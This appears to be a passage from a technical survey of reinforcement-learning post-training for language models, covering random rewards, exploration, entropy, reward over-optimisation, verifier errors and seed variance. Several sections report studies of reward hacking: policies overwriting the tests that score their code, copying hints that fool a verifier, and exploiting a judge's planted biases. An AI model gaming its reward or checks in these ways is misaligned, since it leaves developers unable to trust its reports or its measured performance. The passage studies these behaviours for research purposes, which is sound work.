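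In these experiments, stronger models benefited more from random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training without clipping. Its gradients exploded at around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had no comparable gain. On harder problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved early in training.

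Their theory of why strength matters measures how much useful advantage random rewards take away from right answers. If $n_c$ of the $G$ responses in a group are right, the average loss is

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

In a group of 16 responses, this is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when either 2 or 14 are, so it doesn't simply fall as models get stronger. The loss also equals all the advantage that true rewards would have given the right answers, so the advantage that remains averages zero for both strong and weak models. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for a strong model, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise.

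These experiments also don't rule out leakage. MATH-500 and past AIME problems are public, and Chen and colleagues note that both the base model and the teacher of R1-Distill-Llama-8B show signs of contamination. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed to improve, which suggests that leakage alone isn't enough to produce a gain.

### Where the experiments disagree

Three groups trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on random rewards and tested it on MATH problems:

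| Experiment | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | GRPO gained 21.4 points | No reliable gain |
| Chen and colleagues | GRPO could decline | GRPO often improved |
| Oertell and colleagues | GRPO rose on one seed and fell on another | RLOO stayed flat |

Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used similar hyperparameters but reached opposite conclusions about clipping. One group used Qwen's official system prompt, and the other used the verl codebase's default prompt, which asks for a boxed answer. Chance also matters, because runs without clipping varied widely between seeds. It is a less likely explanation for the gains with clipping in the original set-up, because Shao and colleagues saw gains of 15 to 20 points at every non-zero reward probability they tried, from 0.001 to 0.7, and Wu and colleagues reproduced the improvement. Something in that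 set-up probably raises accuracy, but it may not be clipping alone.

The prompt is a plausible explanation for the gains from random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same group, found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template lowers the base model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only restores the accuracy the model has without the template. When a prompt lowers a model's accuracy, many kinds of change might reverse the loss, including training on random rewards.

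The results for smaller and non-Qwen models conflict too. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved after about 100 steps for Shao and colleagues but not for Chen and colleagues. OLMo2-7B stayed flat on ordinary mathematics questions, while the OLMo-2 checkpoint trained on random tokens improved greatly. The checkpoints and prompts both differed, so it is too broad to conclude that OLMo doesn't respond to random rewards. The 2026 version of *Mirage or Method?* proposes that many of these surprising gains appear only when a model is already well suited to the task.

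### Random rewards as a control

The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious rewards as a control for new training methods. A random-reward run with the same model, prompts and optimiser shows how much accuracy can rise without any information about which answers are right. If a new reward raises accuracy by 20 points and random rewards raise it by 18, the 20-point gain is poor evidence that the new reward works. Random rewards produce a random walk, so the comparison needs several seeds.

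Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with true rewards and 21.4 with random ones, but we can't say that 21.4 of the 29.1 points came from the optimiser and the other 7.7 from the reward, because the model learned different behaviour in each case. With true rewards, its use of Python rose at first and then fell as its reasoning in words improved, whereas with random rewards, Python use kept rising.

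When random rewards fail to improve a model, true rewards may still improve it without teaching it anything new. Unlike a random reward, a true reward can select for a skill that the model already has but rarely uses. OLMo2-7B's gains from true rewards could therefore come from new skills or from old ones.

Oertell and colleagues use random rewards to test the algorithm. An algorithm that follows the true gradient should not change accuracy on average, so a consistent rise or fall across seeds would indicate a bias in the algorithm. Accuracy rose in one of their two GRPO runs and fell in the other, which shows instability but can't establish a bias towards better or worse answers.

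## How does exploration decide which rewarded behaviour is learned?

A policy-gradient method can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. The reward function may give a top score to an elegant proof or to an exploit, but that score doesn't affect training until the policy samples such a response. Two policies trained on the same reward can therefore differ because one happened to sample a response that the other never did.

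### The chance of finding a behaviour

If a behaviour appears in each response with probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent responses is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Probability per response | 8 responses | 64 responses | 4,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 98% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 0.4% |

The last column corresponds to one pass over 500 prompts with eight responses each, but it applies only to behaviour that works on every prompt, such as a stock phrase that the reward model wrongly scores highly. If that phrase has a probability of 0.001 per response, one pass will almost certainly find it. The solution to one hard problem can appear only in responses to that problem, so at the same probability, the policy has a 7.7% chance of finding it in ten passes, or 80 attempts. Adding prompts makes general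 exploits easier to find but doesn't directly help with the hard problem, whereas sampling more responses per prompt helps with both.

The starting model sets the initial $p$. One model may find an exploit in the first pass, but a model that produces it once in a million responses probably never will.

Sampling temperature also changes $p$. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. With two possible tokens, a temperature of 1.5 raises a probability of 0.001 to about 0.01, while a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to about one in a million. But the temperature applies to every token, so raising it also makes errors more likely. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.001 chance of being an error that ruins the answer. At a temperature of 1, 37% of responses contain no such error, but at 1.5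 fewer than one in 10,000 do. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions proposals to vary the temperature between prompts or stages of training.

### Group size and rare correct answers

GRPO's rewards teach it nothing from a group in which every response is right or every response is wrong, because all the advantages are zero. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate the chance that a group does produce an update but contains no example of some rare kind of correct answer. If $\mu$ is the chance that a response is correct and $\tau$ the chance that it is correct in the rare way, the result for a group of $N$ is

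$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N.$$

The first term is the chance that the rare answer doesn't appear. The other two remove the groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. With $\mu=0.5$ and $\tau=0.05$, the chance of an update without the rare answer is 45% for groups of 2, 71% for groups of 4, 66% for groups of 8 and 19% for groups of 32. Small groups often produce no update, and large ones usually include the rare answer. At intermediate sizes, training often strengthens the common answers while the rare one is missing, and the rare one then tends to lose probability.

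One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO at five group sizes. Before training, the model solved 10.9% of test problems in one attempt and 70.5% within 256 attempts.

| Group size | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

The dip in the right-hand column has the predicted shape. Plyusov and colleagues suggest that groups of 2 preserve rare answers because they change the policy slowly. That can't be the whole explanation, since single-attempt performance improved by 25 points with groups of 2, almost as much as the 28 points with groups of 32.

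Larger groups mostly helped GRPO when the only aim is to find some solution. In a small test task in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's final error, averaged over 30 seeds, was 19.4% with groups of 4, 4.4% with groups of 32 and 5.6% with groups of 64.

### Why the more common answer tends to win

The more common of two equally good answers gains on the other even if training uses exact averages instead of samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives this for a policy that stores an adjustable score for each possible answer, like the earlier model with responses A, B and C. As there, the gradient for an answer's score is its probability $p_i$ times its advantage $a_i$. The factor $p_i$ is there because the policy samples the answer that often. If training follows the gradient continuously,

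$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

When two answers have the same reward, the right-hand side is $(p_i-p_j)\,a$, so the more common answer's lead grows as long as correct answers have a positive advantage.

Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10% and a wrong answer 60%. Solving the equation shows that the ratio of the two correct answers' probabilities rises from 3 to about 8 when the policy is right 90% of the time, 24 at 99% and 74 at 99.9%. The optimal policy under a KL penalty would keep the ratio at 3.

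The paper calls this collapse inevitable. With equal rewards, the ratio grows much more slowly than the exponential rate the paper claims, because the advantage shrinks towards zero as the policy stops making mistakes. An entropy bonus or KL penalty also adds a term to the equation, although the paper claims that the equation holds regardless of either.

Training can also favour a common but mediocre answer over a better, rarer one. If the policy gives an answer worth 0.8 with probability 0.3, an answer worth 1 with probability 0.05, and otherwise earns nothing, the terms for these two answers in the equation are about 0.15 and 0.04. Training with exact gradients would eventually reverse this, but a policy that learns from samples may have stopped producing the better answer by then.

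The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, which cancels the factor $p_i$. The policy then converges to one where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In practice, the program estimates the probability from the outcome's frequency in the group, with a floor to prevent extreme values. If six of eight responses give one correct answer and one gives another, their rewards rise from 1 to 1.33 and 8. The method loses some reward when scores are graded, because an answer worth 0.5 keeps half the probability of an answer worth 1. The program must also detect when two responses express the same outcome, which is easy for graphs but hard for essays.

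One experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both early in training, but by the end it nearly always went to the one with 35 paths. With inverse probability scaling, it kept visiting both.

The paper then trained Gemma-3 4B on puzzles with several valid solutions and measured what share of them the policy's samples recovered. With the scaling, this share rose from GRPO's 16.0% to 43.9% on causal graphs, from 31.6% to 90.0% on three-dimensional structures and from 9.5% to 60.7% on logical expressions. The 43.9% is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and frequency floor. Groups of 4 recovered only 17.6%, presumably because four samples give a poor estimate of how common an outcome is. In a search for drug-like molecules, the method found 7,371 different molecules above a reward threshold, compared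 with 5,695 for an established RL method.

### Entropy and entropy bonuses

Researchers often track how much a policy has narrowed by measuring its entropy, $-\sum p\log p$ over the possible next tokens, averaged over the text the policy writes. If only two tokens are possible, entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a 99% probability. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a search agent, reports that entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

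Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found such a fall in eleven open models from four families. They used three RL algorithms, including GRPO and REINFORCE, with no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relation between performance $R$ and entropy $H$ fitted

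$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. At zero entropy the formula gives a ceiling of $b-a$, which suggests that a policy stops improving once it has no entropy left to lose.

The fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the improvement, since a policy that becomes certain of wrong answers loses entropy too. In the random-reward experiments by Chen and colleagues, accuracy could rise whether or not entropy fell. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy as a sign of healthy training.

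Cui and colleagues tried to slow the loss of entropy by restraining updates on the tokens that most strongly combine high probability with high advantage. verl's *Recipe* for these methods reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that entropy also depends on the clipping threshold, whether training reuses samples from older versions of the policy, and the diversity of the training data. It identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which entropy grows until noise overwhelms the useful signal. In its experiments, raising the upper clipping limit prevented collapse, but performance still stalled later.

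An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the objective. If $H$ is the entropy over whole responses, this is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference that gives every response the same probability, so equally rewarded responses are equally likely at the optimum. A solution that can be reached by more of these responses is therefore more likely. In the grid with 35 paths to one destination and 7 to the other, a policy that took every path equally often would reach the first destination 83% of the time. The policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus in that experiment went there almost always, so the bonus did not keep it even at this uneven optimum.

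Plyusov and colleagues compared several ways of preserving rare answers with groups of 8. An entropy bonus raised the share of problems solved in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 69.5%, but a lower learning rate raised it to 69.2%, so most of the bonus's benefit may come from changing the policy less. A KL penalty raised the share to 72.0%. Their own method, which gives less weight to prompts the policy already answers well, raised it to 70.3% and had the highest single-attempt accuracy, 38.6%.

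### When many prompts accept the same wrong answer

So far, each prompt's answers have competed only with one another. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied how this affects reward hacking.

One study trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with 100 possible two-digit answers. This setup is small enough to calculate every probability exactly, so most of the experiments have no sampling noise. On each problem, the verifier accepts the right answer and one wrong answer. The variable $u$ is the fraction of problems on which it accepts the same wrong answer. At $u=1/64$, each problem has its own accepted wrong answer, and at $u=1$, a single wrong answer earns the reward on every problem. The verifier's rate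 of false acceptances is the same in both cases.

The hack fraction is the share of rewarded answers that are wrong, averaged over problems. It was 0.128 before RL, and the optimum under a KL penalty would leave it unchanged. After training, it was 0.025 at $u=1/64$ and 0.160 at $u=1$. True accuracy was 0.974 and 0.840, respectively.

Let $V$ be the pass rate, the share of all responses that the verifier accepts. A wrong answer has an advantage of $1-V$ on problems that accept it and $-V$ on problems that reject it. If the model gives it equally often everywhere and all problems influence one another equally, the combined push is proportional to

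$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V.$$

At a pass rate of 0.5, training makes a wrong answer less likely if it is accepted on a quarter of the problems, and more likely if it is accepted on three quarters. The acceptance rate above which training reinforces a wrong answer rises with the pass rate, so training can amplify a wrong answer early and suppress it later.

Models give a wrong answer more often on some problems than on others, so the cross-problem effect depends partly on how much of the answer's probability lies on problems where it is accepted, with each problem weighted by its influence on the others. This weighted measure predicted the direction of the exact effect for 93% of the averages that Li, Pandey and Chen checked, but for only 70% of individual problems.

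Giving each problem its own copy of the transformer almost eliminated the effect. Each doubling of $u$ then raised the hack fraction by about 0.002, compared with 0.021 for the shared model. At $u=1$, the separate copies kept a true accuracy of 0.959. In another control, which kept the starting model fixed and changed only what the verifier accepted, sharing the transformer suppressed the wrong answer at every $u$ below 1. Repeating the main experiment with 16 problems instead of 64 gave similar results at the same $u$, so the fraction of problems mattered more than the number.

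The table shows how much the hack fraction changed during training under different optimisers, averaged over ten seeds.

| Training | Change at $u=1/64$ | Change at $u=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with sampled groups of 8 | −0.103 | +0.663 |
| Plain gradient descent | −0.077 | +0.867 |

Hacking was higher at $u=1$ in every row, so neither Adam nor exact averaging creates the pattern. Suppression turned into amplification at different values of $u$, from 0.27 under GRPO to 0.07 under plain gradient descent. Under plain gradient descent at $u=1$, true accuracy fell to zero. The first Adam result at $u=1$ is too noisy to count as amplification, with final hack fractions from 0.02 to 0.56. Both Adam runs at $u=1$ finished with a verifier reward of 1.000, so nobody could tell from the training log which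 policy was hacking far more. Suppression also depends on the step size. At an Adam learning rate of 0.01, training amplified even the wrong answers that only one problem accepted.

A KL penalty preserved wrong answers that training would otherwise have removed. At $u=1/64$, raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 brought the change in the hack fraction from −0.104 to zero and cut true accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The ratio rule explains the drop in accuracy, because if 12.8% of rewarded answers remain wrong, accuracy can't exceed 0.872 even if the verifier accepts every response.

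The same mechanism affects which verifier errors are worth fixing. Li, Pandey and Chen compared removing one wrong answer that was accepted on all 64 problems with removing 64 separate wrong answers. Removing the common answer raised true accuracy by 8 points more than removing the separate ones at a learning rate of 0.001, and by 38 points more at 0.003. Much of the gap at 0.001 may not come from sharing parameters across problems, since a policy with separate parameters for each problem showed a gap of 6 points.

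The model is tiny and had already learned the wrong answers before RL, so the experiment doesn't test whether RL would discover them. In a large model, an exploit that works everywhere would have an advantage over a narrower one, because the policy has more chances to find it and training discourages it on fewer prompts.

### Models that never find the exploit

Starting models differ in whether they find a given exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which the policy could overwrite the tests that scored its code. Only two of eight models learned to do this through RL alone. The researchers also trained six models before RL on examples, 1.2% of which contained the hack. Two Qwen models then began hacking within 100 RL steps, while the others, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all.

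Whether a policy learns to exploit a flaw in the reward depends on how often the starting model triggers the flaw, as well as how much reward the flaw gives. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, training with a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing "python" reduced true accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Training with one that accepted answers opening with "Certainly" left it at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in a model that judged responses. Policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, but never the other two.

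Chance sometimes decides which rewarded behaviour a policy learns. In another study in the survey, policies trained against a judge that gave pass-or-fail scores collapsed in five of ten seeds, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. Someone who ran only one of the other five seeds could easily have concluded that the judge was reliable.

When a policy doesn't hack its reward, the reward may therefore be sound, or the optimiser may never have found the flaw or found it too rarely to reinforce it. Khalifa and colleagues' test harness was equally vulnerable in every run, so finding no hacking in Llama-3.1-8B would, on its own, have been poor evidence that the harness was secure.

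## What changes when training on the same reward continues for longer?

A policy that doesn't exploit a flaw in its reward after 100 updates may exploit it after 1,000. Training length is part of the optimiser, so the same reward produces different policies at different checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A later checkpoint usually earns more proxy reward than an earlier one, but it can do better or worse on the intended objective.

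### From better summaries to gibberish

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model to people's choices between pairs of summaries, then used PPO to train policies against it with a range of KL coefficients. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, an over-optimised policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent reused many of the same odd phrases.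 The policies came from separate runs with different KL coefficients, so the experiment varied the strength of optimisation, not just training time.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with both throughout training. The two sets of scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Over-optimisation may have begun earlier, because reward models trained on similar data can share errors that this comparison would miss.

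A single run can also over-optimise a policy on some prompts and under-optimise it on others. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. Stopping earlier would have left the policies even less helpful, so the researchers trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which partly solved the problem.

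They also found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They reasoned that a small change of size $\epsilon$ in the policy changes the reward in proportion to $\epsilon$ but the divergence in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. They took this as a sign that the policy stays close to its starting point for most of training, but the same pattern can appear far from the start. If the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the tilting formula gives an average score that is higher by exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ at any distance.

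### Proxy and gold reward curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train and validate proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the change in gold reward followed

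$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where the fitted constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The gold reward peaks at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-N and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for RL. If the formulas continue to hold, it returns to its starting level at 4 times the peak's divergence for best-of-N and about 7.4 times for RL.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they then tested it up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The RL formula can't be exact near the start, where its slope is infinite. Rafailov and colleagues found that it also fits DPO-type methods. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a smaller one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

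Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to responses unlike those on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep favouring length after it stops helping. Noise in the reward model doesn't by itself explain the fall. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. The proxy then exaggerates the improvement, but further optimisation still helps.

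### Does a KL penalty do more than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold reward. It also made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping early would have. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings.

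In theory, the two methods can produce different policies. The earlier responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. If the policy stores a score for each response and training follows the exact gradient of average reward with no penalty, the probabilities are about 0.33, 0.66 and 0.01 when the divergence reaches 0.30. The optimal policy with a penalty at β = 1 has the same divergence, but its probabilities are 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12.

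Gradient training favours B at first because B is already common, while the penalised optimum puts more probability on C because C's reward is high. The penalised policy therefore earns more proxy reward, 0.82 compared with 0.70. It is the better policy if C's gold reward is also 3, but if C is an exploit with a gold reward of −1, it earns less gold reward, 0.35 compared with 0.65.

A penalised run starts in the same direction as an unpenalised one, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the reference policy. If the penalised run stops well before its optimum, the two methods may give similar policies, which could explain the result for the gold reward.

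Training with a penalty still requires choosing a checkpoint, because the gold reward can peak and then decline, as it did in the sweep by Ono and colleagues.

### Sudden changes

Gao and colleagues report that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied a diverse set of RL environments in 2022 and found that behaviour in some of them changed abruptly as optimisation became stronger. Such a change is called a phase transition.

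Continuing the unpenalised run with A, B and C shows how gradual training can produce one. The values in the table are approximate, time is in arbitrary units, and C is treated as an exploit.

| Time | A | B | C | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
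| 70 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 4.3 |

The policy first learns the good response and then barely changes for a long time. A developer looking at the reward curve at time 50 could easily conclude that training had finished. Around time 80, response C's share rises from 10% to 80% in about five units of time, even though the reward and the update rule haven't changed. C grows slowly while it is rare and then accelerates because its gradient is proportional to its probability.

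Sampling, Adam and shared parameters would all change the timing in a real model, and a policy that learns from samples might stop sampling C before its probability rose. The example still shows why a flat reward curve is weak evidence that a policy has stopped changing.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in gold reward is at most

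$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons increase the useful divergence by only about 2.3. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the largest possible gain by 37%.

The theorem explains why the gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues construct in their proof is the best estimate of the gold reward given the data. Optimising that proxy further never lowers the expected gold reward, so a decline requires a worse proxy.

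They tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. With noise-free labels and the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. A curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3%. With noisy labels, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained about 95–96%.

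Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N and a reweighting of responses sampled from the reference policy, and trained no policies with RL. PPO needs much more divergence than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so a limit calculated from these experiments would probably stop a PPO run too soon.

### When a verifier accepts wrong answers

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied over-optimisation with an automatic verifier instead of a reward model. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so the answer had 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two. The prompt also contained a hint in which the last pair was right and the earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward.

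Qwen2-0.5B was first trained to imitate a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects, then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty. The table gives average percentages over five seeds for two starting mixtures.

| Correct / copied / rejected examples | Accepted before | Accepted after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 / 40 | 69.5 | 99.4 | 30.5 | 2.2 |
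| 40 / 40 / 20 | 80.5 | 98.8 | 31.2 | 0.5 |

With the first mixture, acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five seeds. The experiment is very small. The model has half a billion parameters, training updated only a small set of added weights, and each run sampled 320 responses. All five seeds for a mixture started from the same checkpoint, and the final test used 32 prompts. The model had also learned to copy hints before RL began, so the result shows how quickly RL can amplify an existing hack, not whether RL would discover one.

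Correctness equals the acceptance rate times the share of accepted answers that are correct. Under the first mixture, 56.2% of accepted answers were hacks before RL. If that share had stayed the same, as it would at the KL-penalised optimum, the rise in acceptance would have lifted correctness to about 43.5%. Instead, the share of hacks rose to 97.8%. The verifier rewarded correct answers and hacks equally, so the shift towards hacks came from how training updated the model on that reward.

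The starting policy can determine whether longer training helps. In simulations with exact gradients, Moya and colleagues started every policy with an acceptance rate of two thirds and varied the share of hacks among accepted responses. When that share started at 10%, correctness rose throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. Someone who stopped the 30% run while correctness was still rising would have thought the verifier was good enough. These policies chose among 48 responses to each of eight prompts, and the results also depended on how similarly the policy represented the different kinds of response, so the percentages aren't general thresholds.

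Moya and colleagues prove that one can't tell from the training record when to stop if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, because the record would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. A person who understands the task can still read the answers and judge them. In a further experiment, the researchers checked a random quarter of accepted answers, about 72 per run, and adjusted the updates to discourage the hacks they found. Correctness then reached 95.2%. Because these checks add a new source of feedback, the result isn't evidence about longer training on the original reward.

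### When longer training helps

If a verifier accepts all correct answers and no others, average reward and accuracy on the training prompts are the same quantity, so one can't rise while the other falls. Longer training can then keep helping, with diminishing returns, as in the entropy experiments by Cui, Zhang and colleagues.

Longer training can help even when the verifier is imperfect. In the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen, training suppressed wrong answers that the verifier accepted on only one problem each. The key difference from the hint-copying experiment is whether the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises or falls. A developer can track this share by checking accepted answers by hand at several checkpoints.

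Even when a reward measures correctness perfectly, longer training can change other properties of the policy. Responses can keep getting longer after the gains in reward have slowed. The policy can also lose alternative solutions, so the best checkpoint for one attempt at a problem may not be the best for many attempts.

### Measuring how far a run has gone

Researchers compare runs by training steps, KL divergence or proxy reward, and the choice can change which algorithm looks better.

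Although steps are the easiest measure of training length to count, they are the hardest to compare across experiments. One round in the hint-copying experiment used 16 responses, while one update in the code-generation experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues used about 1,000. The learning rate also affects how much each step changes the policy.

KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, whatever the cause. In PPO runs without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that it grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. PPO also diverged far more than best-of-N. At small divergences, best-of-N had the higher gold reward, but it began to over-optimise at a lower divergence than PPO. Plotting gold reward against divergence could therefore make PPO look safer.

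When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but later reached a higher peak in gold reward. They conclude that divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, because a policy can diverge in ways that don't affect the reward, and a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

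Proxy reward is a fairer basis for comparing methods trained on the same reward, such as RLOO and GRPO in the refusal experiment, but it stops being informative once it reaches its maximum, as it did under both Adam learning rates in the multiplication experiment.

Each run's highest gold reward is the same whichever measure is on the horizontal axis, but finding it requires measuring gold reward at enough checkpoints to avoid missing the peak.

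## How much do seeds, code details and other hyperparameters matter?

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same reward can differ as much as runs of two different algorithms. So a researcher can attribute a difference to the algorithm only if it is larger than what a new seed, another team's code or a different learning rate would produce. Many of the comparisons above include too few runs to show whether it is.

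### One algorithm that looked like two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known demonstration that seeds matter. They trained a simulated robot called HalfCheetah to run, using TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that limits the KL divergence between each policy and the next. They did this ten times with identical settings but different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test comparing them gave a p-value of 0.0016.

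That p-value exaggerates how surprising the result is. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most lopsided split has about a 0.8% chance of occurring. The experiment shows that seeds alone can produce such a gap, but not how often they do. Still, *How Many Random Seeds?* notes that all the deep RL papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

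The gap in scores needed to show that two algorithms differ depends on the task. Over five seeds, PPO averaged 2,790 points on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a standard error of 62, and 2,201 on HalfCheetah, with a standard error of 323. If a rival algorithm also had five runs and the same standard errors, its average would have to differ from PPO's by about 200 points on Hopper and 1,050 on HalfCheetah to be significant at the 5% level in a t-test.

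More seeds make smaller differences between algorithms detectable, but only slowly. Researchers need about 17 runs per algorithm for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference equal to the standard deviation between seeds, and about 64 for a difference half that size. Repeating a run with the same seed may not give identical results, since some GPU operations can vary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends measuring the variance instead of expecting identical outputs.

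The test set also adds noise. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the test set grew to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and about 2 with 500.

### Code details that outweigh the algorithm

Henderson and colleagues also compared three implementations of TRPO using the same network. The implementations averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah. PPO scored 2,201, so its lead over TRPO ranges from about 260 points, which is well within the noise, to about 2,000, depending on the TRPO implementation.

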